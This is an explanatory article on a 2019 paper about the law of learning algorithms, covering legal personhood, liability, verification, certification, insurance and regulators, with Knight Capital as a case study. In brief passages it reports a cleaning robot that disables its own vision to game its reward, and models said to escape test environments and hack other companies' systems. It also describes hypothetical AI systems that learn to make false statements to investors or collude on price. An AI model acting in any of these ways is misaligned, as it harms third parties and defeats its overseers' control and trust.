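# "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" by Philip Treleaven, Jeremy Barnett and Adriano Koshiyama

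## The 2019 article and the problem it addressed

*Algorithms: Law and Regulation* is an article about how the law should treat computer programs that learn and act with little human control. Philip Treleaven, Jeremy Barnett and Adriano Koshiyama published it in February 2019 in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society (volume 52, issue 2, pages 32–40). An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. For most of the history of software, a person wrote those steps. The article focuses on programs that derive their steps from data, and on who is responsible when such a program breaks the law or hurts someone.

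Treleaven was professor of computing at University College London (UCL) and director of the UK Centre for Financial Computing & Analytics. Barnett was a barrister specialising in regulation and a part-time judge, and had led a research group on virtual courts at Leeds University. Koshiyama was a doctoral student in computer science at UCL, funded by the Brazilian government. Barnett told a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence in October 2017 that Treleaven had drawn him into the subject, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

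*Computer* is a magazine for engineers. Barnett, Koshiyama and Treleaven also wrote a short companion essay for lawyers, "Algorithms and the law", on the legal news site Legal Futures. They wanted to start a discussion in the legal profession about what algorithms mean for firms, software developers, insurers and lawyers, and they referred readers to "a longer paper" on whether an algorithm should have legal personality.

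The essay is undated, as is the notice announcing it from Gough Square Chambers, one of Barnett's two sets of chambers. It dates from 2017 or later, because it cites principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, published that year. In October 2017 Barnett also presented a joint paper called "Algorithms and the Law" at the London School of Economics. Its abstract, in the Construction Blockchain Consortium's *CBC Seminar* (2017) listing, matches parts of the essay almost word for word. The seminar paper is therefore probably the "longer paper", and probably an early version of the 2019 article too, though the similar wording is the only evidence for either link. Like the essay, the seminar paper was intended for people who knew the law but had limited knowledge of the technology, according to the host's copy of the abstract, the Systemic Risk Centre's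 *Algorithms and the Law*.

### Three examples and three legal problems

In the abstract of their 2019 article, Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama gave three examples, each of which raises problems for a different area of law. They wrote that algorithms that sift CVs behave in unethical, discriminatory and illegal ways, that algorithms used in criminal sentencing cannot justify their decisions, and that the predictive software in autonomous vehicles will make life-and-death decisions.

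The rule on CV-sifting is clear enough, since discrimination law already binds employers, but breaches are hard to find. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, while the pattern shows only across thousands. The discrimination also need not be intentional. Karen Yeung, then professor of law at King's College London, told the Lords committee that these systems can reinforce biases already present in historic data. Barnett's undated slides, *The Law of Algorithms and Algorithmic Dispute Resolution*, include an older and easier case, in which a European court ruled in 2011 against insurance premiums that favoured women. The calculation openly used the customer's sex, so the judges could identify the source of the difference. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions may reach a similar result through many facts that correlate with being a woman.

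A defendant who wants to appeal a sentence has to know the reasons for it, and a number from a program does not provide them. In the UK Parliament transcript, Yeung included this among what she called process values, which concern whether anyone can explain the output and whether the person affected can contest it. Barnett went further in the same session, saying he would love to see Britain adopt a French law, which his slides date to 1978, under which a machine cannot make a decision about a human.

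When a vehicle causes harm, the question is who pays. Chris Reed, professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, told the committee it might be the designer of the technology, the designer of the car or the operator who failed to intervene. He was confident that a court would always find an answer, but expected the process to be slow and horribly expensive, because designers in another country might hold the evidence about how the system worked. Yeung saw a deeper problem. Negligence, the usual basis for such claims, depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If a system has learned its behaviour, even its developer may not have foreseen it, in which case the chain of causation breaks and the injured person gets nothing.

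Barnett did not accept that such a gap had opened yet. He told the peers that existing law was "holding the line", but he worried about a later stage, when systems trade with each other in clusters and nobody can predict what a cluster will do. This is a modest diagnosis for someone proposing new law, and it makes the case for acting early depend on a forecast.

### Why learning algorithms are harder to govern

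The 2019 article depends on a distinction that Barnett and Treleaven had already drawn in *Algorithmic Dispute Resolution* (2017). Rule-based systems store knowledge as IF-THEN rules, whereas machine-learning programs learn without explicit programming and can change when exposed to new data.

A rule-based version of the CV-sifter might reject every applicant without a driving licence. A lawyer can read that rule, ask whether the job involves driving, and demand that the firm delete it. A learning version starts from several thousand old applications, each marked with whether the firm hired the person, and adjusts many numerical weights until its scores match those past decisions. Its scores may track driving licences, sex and age, although no line of its code refers to them. The lawyer then has no written rule to show a tribunal, and an expert often has no written specification against which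 to judge the program faulty.

A program's behaviour can also change after release, in which case a test result covers only the version tested. Barnett asked the Lords committee to imagine that an algorithm's owner goes bankrupt or sells it, and the algorithm then "begins to learn and do its own thing". This scenario requires a program that keeps retraining on live data with nobody in charge of it. Developers train many learning programs once and freeze them until the next version, and a regulator can treat each new version as a new product.

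It is also harder to recover the reasons for a decision from a trained network than from handwritten software. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company NVIDIA raised a fair objection to this, also in the UK Parliament evidence. He told the committee that complex programs have designed bridges and aircraft for years, and that no one can grasp those programs whole either. Engineers split them into pieces, test the pieces and assemble them, and he thought the same approach would work for AI. He was right that ordinary software is less transparent than people suppose. But an engineer who splits up a handwritten program knows what each piece is for and can test it against that purpose, whereas the weights in a trained network aren't labelled by purpose.

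Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Barnett told the committee that the people who write trading algorithms will not reveal how they work, so the only real way to test one is to send it dummy trades and watch what it does. A court or regulator can order a firm to disclose its files, but that is of little use if the firm itself does not know how its algorithm works.

On his slides, Barnett called the learning algorithm "the big concern" and showed how it complicates an ordinary lawsuit. Someone harmed by an algorithm has to decide which human to sue, and Barnett listed eleven candidates: the commissioner, designer, specification writer, programmer, licensor or distributor, installer, tester or trainer, supplier of the data set, subcontractor, owner and end user. A court can in principle trace the fault in a fixed program to one of them, but a learning program may cause harm through the combination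 of its method, data and use, even if the designer's method was sound, the supplier's data was accurate and the user followed the manual.

The 21 references of the 2019 article range from data protection and fairness to technical work on AI safety. One of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes how a learning system can do harm that its designers did not intend. In one example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess disables its own vision. Yeung's point about foreseeability is the legal version of this concern. Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also took up this concern in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), asking how legal doctrine should adapt to computers that generate their own solutions free of direct human control.

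### The background in finance

Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama started from share trading, where programs decide when to buy and sell and at what price. According to their companion essay, such programs accounted for 70% to 80% of US equity trades, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010 took $600 billion off the value of US stocks in 20 minutes. Regulators had responded, so finance offered a working example of law applied to algorithms.

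Barnett and colleagues write that legislation such as MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, banned some trading practices out of concern about market manipulation. It also required high-frequency traders, whose programs place very large numbers of orders at great speed, to keep their records and trading algorithms for at least five years. In the 2017 seminar abstract, they added that regulators required firms to show that they had tested their algorithms thoroughly, that the algorithms achieved "best execution" (the best available terms for the client) and that they were not manipulating the market.

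The duty to keep algorithms is based on the assumption that the software does not change as it runs. An investigator with a stored copy of a fixed program and the day's market data can reproduce what the program did that day. If the program was retraining as it traded, the investigator needs the exact version that was live at the moment of the trade, and probably the data it was trained on.

Reed doubted that finance was the right model. He told the Lords that financial law regulates the financial services industry, and regulates algorithms only through the industry's use of them, whereas a law aimed at "algorithms" as such would end up covering his smart fridge. His objection has force, because a trading firm typically holds an authorisation it can lose and has a specialist authority watching it, while an employer who buys CV-sifting software usually has no such authorisation or supervisor.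 Applying the financial rules to hiring or sentencing would therefore require creating a supervisor as well as copying the duties.

Treleaven had meanwhile been working on the supervisor's side of the problem. Regulation had become very expensive. Treleaven and Batrinca (2017), in *Algorithmic Regulation*, cited an estimate that by July 2016 US banks had spent $24 billion and 61 million staff hours complying with the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that followed the financial crisis. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which had monitored 25,000 firms, had to take on 21,000 small ones with much the same resources. Treleaven and Batrinca proposed automating supervision, modelled on algorithmic trading. One program would guide new firms through the rule book, and another would scan social media for complaints. Firms would report in a standard machine-readable format, and regulators would simulate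 new rules before adopting them. The most ambitious proposal was to turn the regulations themselves into executable code and store firms' reports on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard for any one party to alter.

They illustrated the last idea with a few dozen lines of code for a payment of $50,000 from a British party to one in North Korea. The program checks both countries against a list of those under US sanctions, finds North Korea there, refuses the transfer and returns the reason. They preferred code that states conditions because it is easier to prove correct than code that spells out a sequence of operations. This works because the sanctions rule is a list, unlike rules such as "do not discriminate" or "drive with reasonable care".

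Treleaven and Batrinca also warned in the paper about hasty rules. Citing a British government study, they noted that some proposals made after the Flash Crash, such as lodging algorithms with regulators, might have increased the risk to the financial system as a whole.

Barnett came to the subject through the courts. In their 2017 paper, Barnett and Treleaven began with online systems that already settled consumer disputes, such as eBay's, which handled 60 million disagreements a year. They proposed something similar for large commercial contracts, with construction as the test case. The partners would agree in advance to use the system and file their documents in a blockchain repository during the project. If they had a dispute, software would find the relevant documents and help each side work out its best and worst alternatives to a settlement. A mediation algorithm would then look for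 terms that both could accept, without deciding who was right. A party that disliked the terms could still go to court. The system was still only a design in October 2017, when Barnett told the Lords that he hoped to deploy it within a year.

Both of these 2017 papers describe software that does legal work, checking payments and sorting documents. The 2019 article is about software that the law has to control. Its authors already wanted more automation in courts and regulators' offices. In the Lords, Barnett presented the governance of algorithms as a "tremendous opportunity" for Britain, as well as a matter of safety.

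### The programme

Barnett and colleagues summarized their remedy in the companion essay. They expected a growing need for formal training, testing and verification of intelligent algorithms, as well as for certification, regulation, insurance and a legal status.

The article uses several of these words more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Testing assesses the risks of using an algorithm. It takes two forms: formal verification, which mathematically proves or disproves that the algorithm meets a stated specification, and cross-validation, which estimates how well its results hold up in practice, normally by trying it on data held back from its training. Certification confirms that the algorithm conforms to a published standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization. An audit, the main subject of the authors' later work, uses stated criteria to assess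 whether an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. Regulation is the loosest term, and Yeung complained to the Lords that people use it for different things; here it means binding rules and a public authority that can enforce them.

"Algorithms: Law and Regulation" acknowledges that learning algorithms make testing and certification "immensely challenging", because they adapt without anyone having programmed them to. The programme therefore relies on two tools that work least well on the systems that prompted it. This may be one reason legal status was so high on the list. The October 2017 abstract introduces it with the words "most importantly", which the 2019 article omits. Barnett also told the Lords in October 2017 that the paper on the idea was "rather mischievous" and written for debate.

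## Whether an algorithm should be a person in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. A company has this capacity separately from the people who own and run it. It can own a building, sign a contract, borrow money, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its debts are paid from its own assets, so if it fails, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. This protection, called limited liability, has conditions. According to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a company in England must register with the state, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

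The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes that theorists often treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ between kinds of person. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of personality, though they are not people or groups of people. A legislature could therefore extend the status to software, and the dispute is about whether it should.

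### The argument from doing business

Barnett and colleagues began their case with the company, which has "the rights and obligations of a person", and went straight on to the claim that algorithms "are rapidly emerging as artificial persons". The companion essay leaves out the step between the two. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, a paper whose 22 authors include all three authors of the 2019 article, filled it in. With one implied premise made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

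1. Algorithms now do business, or act as go-betweens, with people, companies and other algorithms.
2. The law treats companies as persons so that they can do business.
3. Algorithms therefore also need the status of an artificial person.

The first premise is true, and it has become more important since 2019. The Law Commission describes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. It gives hypothetical examples of an agent negotiating a room price with a hotel's agent, and of two competitors' agents colluding on price without either firm knowing.

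But a thing doesn't have to be a person to take part in business, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that trading algorithms have long concluded agreements with each other on behalf of ordinary legal persons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he accepted that autonomous systems strain the existing rules, for instance when a program makes a mistake, but thought courts could resolve such cases without inventing a new kind of person. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he added that American legislation such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates contracts made by software. The law treats an algorithm's error as its user's own, so the user is bound by it.

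The three authors stated as fact that algorithms are already emerging as artificial persons, but they were much less sure that algorithms should have that status. Barnett and colleagues wrote in one place that intelligent algorithms will increasingly require a status in law, and in another only that they "consider whether" algorithms should have legal personality. Koshiyama and colleagues repeated the prediction almost word for word in 2024, citing the 2019 article. But they introduced the reasoning with "the argument is that" and left it in a list of questions they had not covered extensively, and their method for auditing algorithms does not depend on it.

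The prediction has not come true so far. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A group of experts replied in an open letter that this would be ethically and legally inappropriate. The Law Commission reports that by July 2025 nobody had taken the idea further. Saudi Arabia did grant "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but Chesterman called this a gimmick and described Sophia as a chatbot with a face.

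### The three legal examples

Barnett and colleagues supported their claim with three examples. They gave no names or citations for two of them, and the citation for the third has the wrong year.

In the first, they reported a recent ruling that software could not make a contract for an insurance company. They named neither the case nor the court, so a reader cannot check what the judge decided. If their account is accurate, the ruling is evidence against the prediction, because the court declined to treat software as a legal actor. The ruling could still support the recommendation if the court also held that the insurer was not bound, since people who bought insurance from a website could then be left without cover. They did not report whether the court held this.

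"Algorithms: Law and Regulation" also cites section 156A of the "Companies Act 1986", which requires a company director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The section is actually in the Companies Act 2006. Parliament passed it in 2015 to stop companies from sitting on one another's boards. It would keep an algorithm off a board even if Parliament made the algorithm an artificial person, because companies are artificial persons too. The paper obscures this by defining an artificial person as something that the law considers, for certain purposes, "to be a natural person", although a company is never a natural person in law.

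The last example is a venture capital firm that, according to press reports, appointed an algorithm to vote on whether to invest in a company. This is almost certainly the Hong Kong firm that announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Chesterman found that under Hong Kong law the firm had not appointed Vital to anything. The firm's managing partner conceded some years later that it had merely treated the program as a board member with observer status. The human directors could take the program's advice, but they remained responsible for the decision.

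### Who pays for a £10 million loss

The strongest practical reason for making something a legal person is that an injured party can then sue it. Suppose a trading firm with £50 million in assets runs a program that sends out many mistaken orders, and a court awards another investor £10 million for the resulting loss. The program's legal status determines who has to pay.

| Status of the program | Who owes the £10 million | What the investor receives |
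|---|---|---|
| Tool | The firm | £10 million |
| Agent | The firm, as the agent's principal | £10 million |
| Person with £1 million of its own | The program | £1 million |
| Person with £1 million and £9 million of insurance | The program and its insurer | £10 million |

If the law treats the program as a tool, the mistake is the firm's and the firm pays for it, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the software supplier. The result is normally the same if the law treats the program as an agent, because a principal is responsible for what its agent does with its authority. The firm might argue that it had authorised trades only up to a certain size, and the investor would reply that the firm had connected the program to the market and let others rely on its orders. Treating the program as an agent therefore adds a dispute about authority, but it does not give the investor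 another defendant who can pay.

If the program is a person, the firm can lose at most the £1 million it put in, and the investor bears the other £9 million. The investor could try to show that the firm had been careless, but this is harder than holding the firm to its own orders. Chesterman warned that firms would have an incentive to move their risks onto electronic persons. In his 2026 chapter, he described a manufacturer telling an accident victim to claim from the car itself, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. Insurance solves the problem, as the last row shows, but the firm could have bought the same policy if the program were a tool.

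"Algorithms: Law and Regulation" describes the case of Knight Capital, a market-making firm whose untested trading algorithm lost $440 million in 30 minutes and destroyed the company. Knight bore the loss because the orders were legally its own. If the algorithm had been a separate legal person with little money of its own, the firms that traded with it could have claimed only that money.

A defender of personhood can answer that companies already make this possible. A trading firm can set up a subsidiary with £1 million, let it run the program, and leave the same £9 million shortfall. Chesterman concedes that shielding investors is often the point of using a company, and that the law accepts this because it encourages investment. But a subsidiary's name shows that its liability is limited, its human directors owe duties, and a court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the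 owners if they abuse the arrangement. A new kind of person would need equivalent safeguards. Since a firm can already limit its exposure by using an ordinary company, a legislature gains little by inventing something else.

### Whether personhood would fill a gap

Chesterman's main objection, made in 2020, is that although most legal systems could create a new category of person, arguments from convenience do not show that they should. In his 2026 chapter, he writes more bluntly that no legal system has to do so and that all should refrain for now. He also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company is a group of humans and an investigator can ultimately trace its decisions to them. With an AI system, even its makers may be unable to explain what it did.

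This doesn't settle the matter, because temples and rivers are not groups of humans either. But countries have generally given nature rights without obligations, so that people can go to court on its behalf. Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama want an algorithm to be able to do business and answer for the consequences, and it would need money to do that.

The Law Commission took no side and proposed no reforms in its paper. It listed three reasons for granting legal personality: filling gaps in liability, encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability, and giving AI systems an incentive to behave safely. It set these against the risk that systems would become "liability shields" for developers, and the difficulty of letting a program hold assets from which claimants could be paid. The incentive argument looks weak because, as Chesterman notes, a fine would change an AI system's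 behaviour only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain. A company responds to fines because its managers do not want to lose money or their jobs.

The argument from gaps in the law is more serious. The Law Commission tests existing doctrine with the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody knows. Its makers had designed it to avoid people, tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable standard. They could argue that they could not have foreseen the injury, which is the gap that Karen Yeung described to the House of Lords committee. But the law of negligence does not require them to have foreseen the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, so the risk that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child is foreseeable enough.

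The infant's claim may still fail if the makers took every reasonable precaution, because they would not have breached their duty of care. The infant would then get no compensation. This is a gap, although the law also leaves some injuries uncompensated when no machine is involved. Making the robot a legal person would not automatically fill it. The court would have to decide whether the robot itself had taken reasonable care, and whose standard to apply, since it may be better than a human at some tasks and worse at others.

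The question is harder in criminal law. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves its communications with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell more. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the company commits an offence only if it knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. If nobody checked the messages, a prosecutor may be unable to prove either. Treating the system as a tool does not help, because a tool has no knowledge that could be attributed to the company. Making the system a legal person would help only if a court were willing to decide what it knew. Parliament could instead make it an offence for a company to fail to supervise such a system, so that a court would not have to decide what the system knew.

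Any law making algorithms persons would also have to say which algorithms qualify and how to identify each one. The Law Commission doubts that a spam filter should qualify, and reports that theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as thresholds. It adds that an algorithmic person would need some means of identification, like a human's name and date of birth. Identifying a learning algorithm is difficult because its owner can run a thousand copies at once or retrain it overnight. A claimant would need to know whether the copy that caused the loss is legally the same person as the one that holds the bank account.

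### Companies run by algorithms

Algorithms might also acquire some of the powers of a person without new legislation. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that a human could form a limited liability company under US law, add an AI system as a member, and then resign, leaving the company with the AI as its only member. Chesterman calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured", but thinks it suggests how legal personality might be adapted in future.

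Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, treated Bayern's idea as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies with no human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody for the police to arrest is a great advantage. He doubted that governments could prevent this, since they often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a jurisdiction with looser rules. Britain has some protection, because the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. That director could still do whatever the program recommended, but a court could hold them responsible.

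If Bayern is right, algorithms could become artificial persons much as Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama predicted, but through a loophole in company law and without the testing, certification or insurance they wanted.

### Making developers liable instead

Recent proposals in the United States would instead make it easier to hold existing legal persons responsible. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a bill on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

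The victim of such a break-in has no contract with the developer, and nobody told the model to attack. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would have to prove that the developer was careless. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft that followed would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It calls this liability regime ambitious, but notes that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

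Other proposals have the same aim. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, drafted a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms from frontier models, so a victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. None of these proposals is law.

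Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama wanted personhood for algorithms to give an injured person somebody to sue. Developer liability does this too, and it usually provides a defendant with assets. It also puts the cost on a party that can change the model. Chesterman recommends a similar course for the near term: traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and a requirement that those responsible have enough money or insurance to pay for potential harm.

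The SAFE AI Act would not cover every algorithm that "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" is concerned with. A modest CV-sifter or trading program is not a frontier model, so people harmed by one would have to rely on the ordinary law. The developer is also not always the right party to pay. If the firm in the £10 million example had bought a sound model and switched off its trading limits, the firm would be at fault, and treating the program as the firm's tool already leads to that conclusion.

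## Testing, certification, insurance and a regulator

Liability rules provide compensation after harm happens. Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama also wanted controls that apply before then, beginning with testing a system before anyone relies on it.

### What the two kinds of test establish

Formal verification needs a program and a specification precise enough for a mathematical proof. The CV-sifter's specification might require that changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score. The verifier tries to prove that this holds for every possible application, or to find a pair of applications that breaks the rule. A proof is stronger than any number of successful trials because it also covers applications nobody has thought of.

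It is hard to prove that a trained network meets a requirement. Koshiyama and colleagues list "complete" techniques, which can in principle always determine whether it does, but may take impractically long on a large network. They also list "incomplete" techniques, which are faster. These calculate a range that the output must fall within, but if the range is too wide, they can't determine whether the network meets the requirement. The paper's own formula for verification is less strict than either. It estimates a probability from the share of inputs close to a typical one that meet the requirement, so even if a tester samples a thousand such inputs and all of them pass, another may still fail.

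A proof also shows only that the sifter meets its specification. The sifter could satisfy the line about recorded sex and still mark women down for career breaks. A lawyer can't simply ask for a proof that the sifter is fair, because, as Koshiyama and colleagues point out, no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

Cross-validation needs no specification, only past cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old applications. The developer splits them into five groups of 2,000, trains the model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test once. The average result estimates how the model will do on new applications:

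expected loss ≈ average of L(y, f(x)) over the held-back data

Here x is an application, f(x) is the model's answer, y is the recorded answer and L is the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for each mistake and the model is right seven times in ten, the estimate is 0.3.

The estimate holds only while new applications resemble old ones, so Koshiyama and colleagues put methods for detecting "drift" in the same row as cross-validation. An average can also hide rare disasters, so they add a measure that averages the worst result within a small distance of each input. In hiring, a worse problem is that y records what the firm did, not what it should have done. If the firm turned away good female applicants for years, a model that also turns them away will score well.

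### What a certificate covers

For certification, Barnett and colleagues listed ISO, IEEE and FDA standards together, but ISO and IEEE publish standards, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a public authority that can keep a medical device off the market. Standards also vary in strictness. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI standard that Koshiyama and colleagues describe, offers guidance and a shared vocabulary, so an examiner would have few grounds for failing a system. They left open who should issue certificates, how that body would differ from the auditor, and whether a system needs one certificate or several.

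A certificate, like a test result, covers only one version, so if the sifter retrains every night, its certificate is out of date the next day. A regulator could ban learning after certification or require a new certificate after each update, but either rule would remove much of the point of using a learning system.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under *Article 43*, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a provider might document that the sifter retrains monthly by a fixed method, and that each new version goes live only if its accuracy and the gap between men's and women's pass rates stay within stated limits. This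 is a sensible way to handle planned learning, but unplanned changes, which worried the three authors more, can lead to a new assessment only if somebody notices them.

Another possibility is to certify the developer. In 2018 the FDA was developing a "Pre-Cert" programme that would, according to the law firm Mintz (2018), certify software developers to market medical devices instead of reviewing specific products. This approach suits software that is updated often, but a competent firm can still release a bad update.

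### Knight Capital

According to Barnett and colleagues, a rogue algorithm destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, losing $440 million in 30 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and found in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm was not entirely destroyed, as its parent merged with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

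The cause was a series of ordinary software maintenance mistakes rather than a rogue algorithm. Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

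In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When trading began, the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which set off Power Peg there as well. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages.

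Knight's router ran fixed code, so the case is poor evidence about algorithms that learn, but it is a good test of the proposed controls.

Formal verification of the new code would probably have found no fault, since that code worked. Verifying Power Peg in 2005 against the rule "stop when the order is full" would have found the fault, but few firms would pay for proofs about code they have stopped using. The SEC thought a simple retest could have found it too. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the router did not make predictions from data. A certificate for the new version would have been accurate for only seven of the eight servers.

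Certifying the firm's procedures comes closer, but Knight already had such a certificate. A 2010 SEC rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, five months before the failure, but the document mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the mistake was unintentional and that all of them believed the firm complied.

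Two cheaper measures, a second technician checking the servers and an automatic limit, could have prevented most or all of the loss. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, and the firm ended up holding unwanted positions of several billion dollars. Neither measure requires anyone to understand the algorithm. The companion essay does not mention such measures, though Koshiyama and colleagues later listed "circuit-breaking" among the measures for systems in use.

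A regulator and a binding rule were already in place but did not prevent Knight's loss. The rule let the SEC punish the firm without proving that anyone intended harm. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software.

### Products and professions

Barnett and colleagues suggested learning from the European system that keeps unsafe goods off the market. Koshiyama and colleagues explained that the system is attractive because it places the main duties on the manufacturer and lesser but serious ones on distributors and retailers. For the sifter, the developer would have to design and test it properly, and a reseller would have to check the paperwork and pass on warnings. It would then be obvious which of the eleven candidates on Barnett's list an injured person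 should sue first.

Product law traditionally concentrates on the moment when a product goes on sale. A kettle changes little over the following year, but software that is updated weekly is in effect a new product every week, so a retailer who checked the first version knows little about the thirtieth.

The analogy is weaker still when a firm builds on another firm's model. A kettle maker can test a sample of the thermostats it buys and reject a bad batch. A recruitment firm that sends CVs to another company's language model usually cannot inspect how the model works, and the supplier may replace the model whenever it chooses. To its customers, the recruitment firm is the manufacturer, but the supplier controls the most important component and may know nothing about its use in hiring.

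The other analogy is with professions. Koshiyama and colleagues imagined licensed AI engineers and a certified "responsible AI officer", similar to the data protection officers many organisations already have. This approach suits changing software better in one respect, because the same person remains responsible from one version to the next. Someone who could lose a licence also has a reason to refuse a rushed release.

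But an engineer who approves a bridge examines a finished design. An algorithm updated weekly would need a new signature each week, and signing easily becomes routine, as the nine signatures at Knight suggest. Engineers who build on another firm's model would also be vouching for something they cannot examine. A licence could still cover what engineers control, such as how the firm tested the combined system, what limits it set, and who can switch it off.

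### How an insurer would set the price

Koshiyama and colleagues expected insurance to become a significant requirement for companies that automate decisions. They wrote that pricing it would require understanding each kind of risk, such as bias or lack of robustness, but they did not show how to calculate the price.

Suppose 1,000 employers insure their CV-sifting algorithms, 2% of them face a claim each year, and the average claim costs £500,000. The insurer expects to pay 20 claims a year, costing £10 million in total. That is £10,000 per employer, and the insurer adds something for expenses and profit to set the premium.

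To estimate the 2% and the £500,000, the insurer needs records of past claims for similar uses. It also needs to know which version of the software each employer runs, how many decisions the software makes, how it performed in tests and what near misses there have been. These records go out of date when the software changes. In an essay for the OECD's AI policy site, Koshiyama and colleagues recommended repeating audits after updates, which would at least give insurers current information.

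Claims can also be a poor guide to harm. Rejected applicants rarely discover discrimination, so an unfair sifter may face few claims. Past losses may not indicate the size of the next one. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million ten months before its disaster, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. An insurer that knew about that loss might still not have expected one sixty times as large.

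If all 1,000 employers use the same model, their claims may arrive together. The long-run average could still be £10,000 per employer a year, but the insurer might pay nothing for 49 years and £500 million in the fiftieth. It would have to hold far more capital, cap its payments or exclude failures of a shared model from the policy. Insurance therefore works better for scattered mistakes by individual firms than for a fault in a model that everyone uses.

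### A new regulator, existing ones or code

Barnett and colleagues wrote that there was "an argument over" whether to create a regulator with a code of sanctions, like the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety authority, though they did not quite propose one. The Executive covers many industries, and for most workplaces it inspects, investigates accidents and prosecutes rather than approving anything in advance. A similar body for algorithms would let an employer install a sifter without prior approval, and would step in if something went wrong.

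In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued that developers should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. They would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken satisfactory steps to prevent misuse. For example, a self-driving system might have to be as safe per mile as a typical car from 2012. The agency could approve it for motorways only and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere. For less dangerous algorithms, the agency could set standards or require disclosure.

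Tutt gave three reasons for a single agency: buyers cannot judge complex algorithms for themselves, courts are slow to trace harm back to a person, and some failures could be very serious. He thought leaving regulation to the states would produce rules that varied from state to state. Dividing it among existing federal agencies could mean that the same algorithm was regulated differently in a car and in a drone.

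Tutt's main evidence is the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died, most of them children. The next year Congress required drugs to be reviewed before sale. In 1960 the FDA held up an application to sell the sedative thalidomide, and during the delay it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. This is strong evidence that prior approval can prevent disasters. But the American authorities learned of the danger while patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and a developer can release software everywhere on the same day. A drug's ingredients also stay the same after approval, whereas software changes, so the agency Tutt proposes would have to decide which updates need another review.

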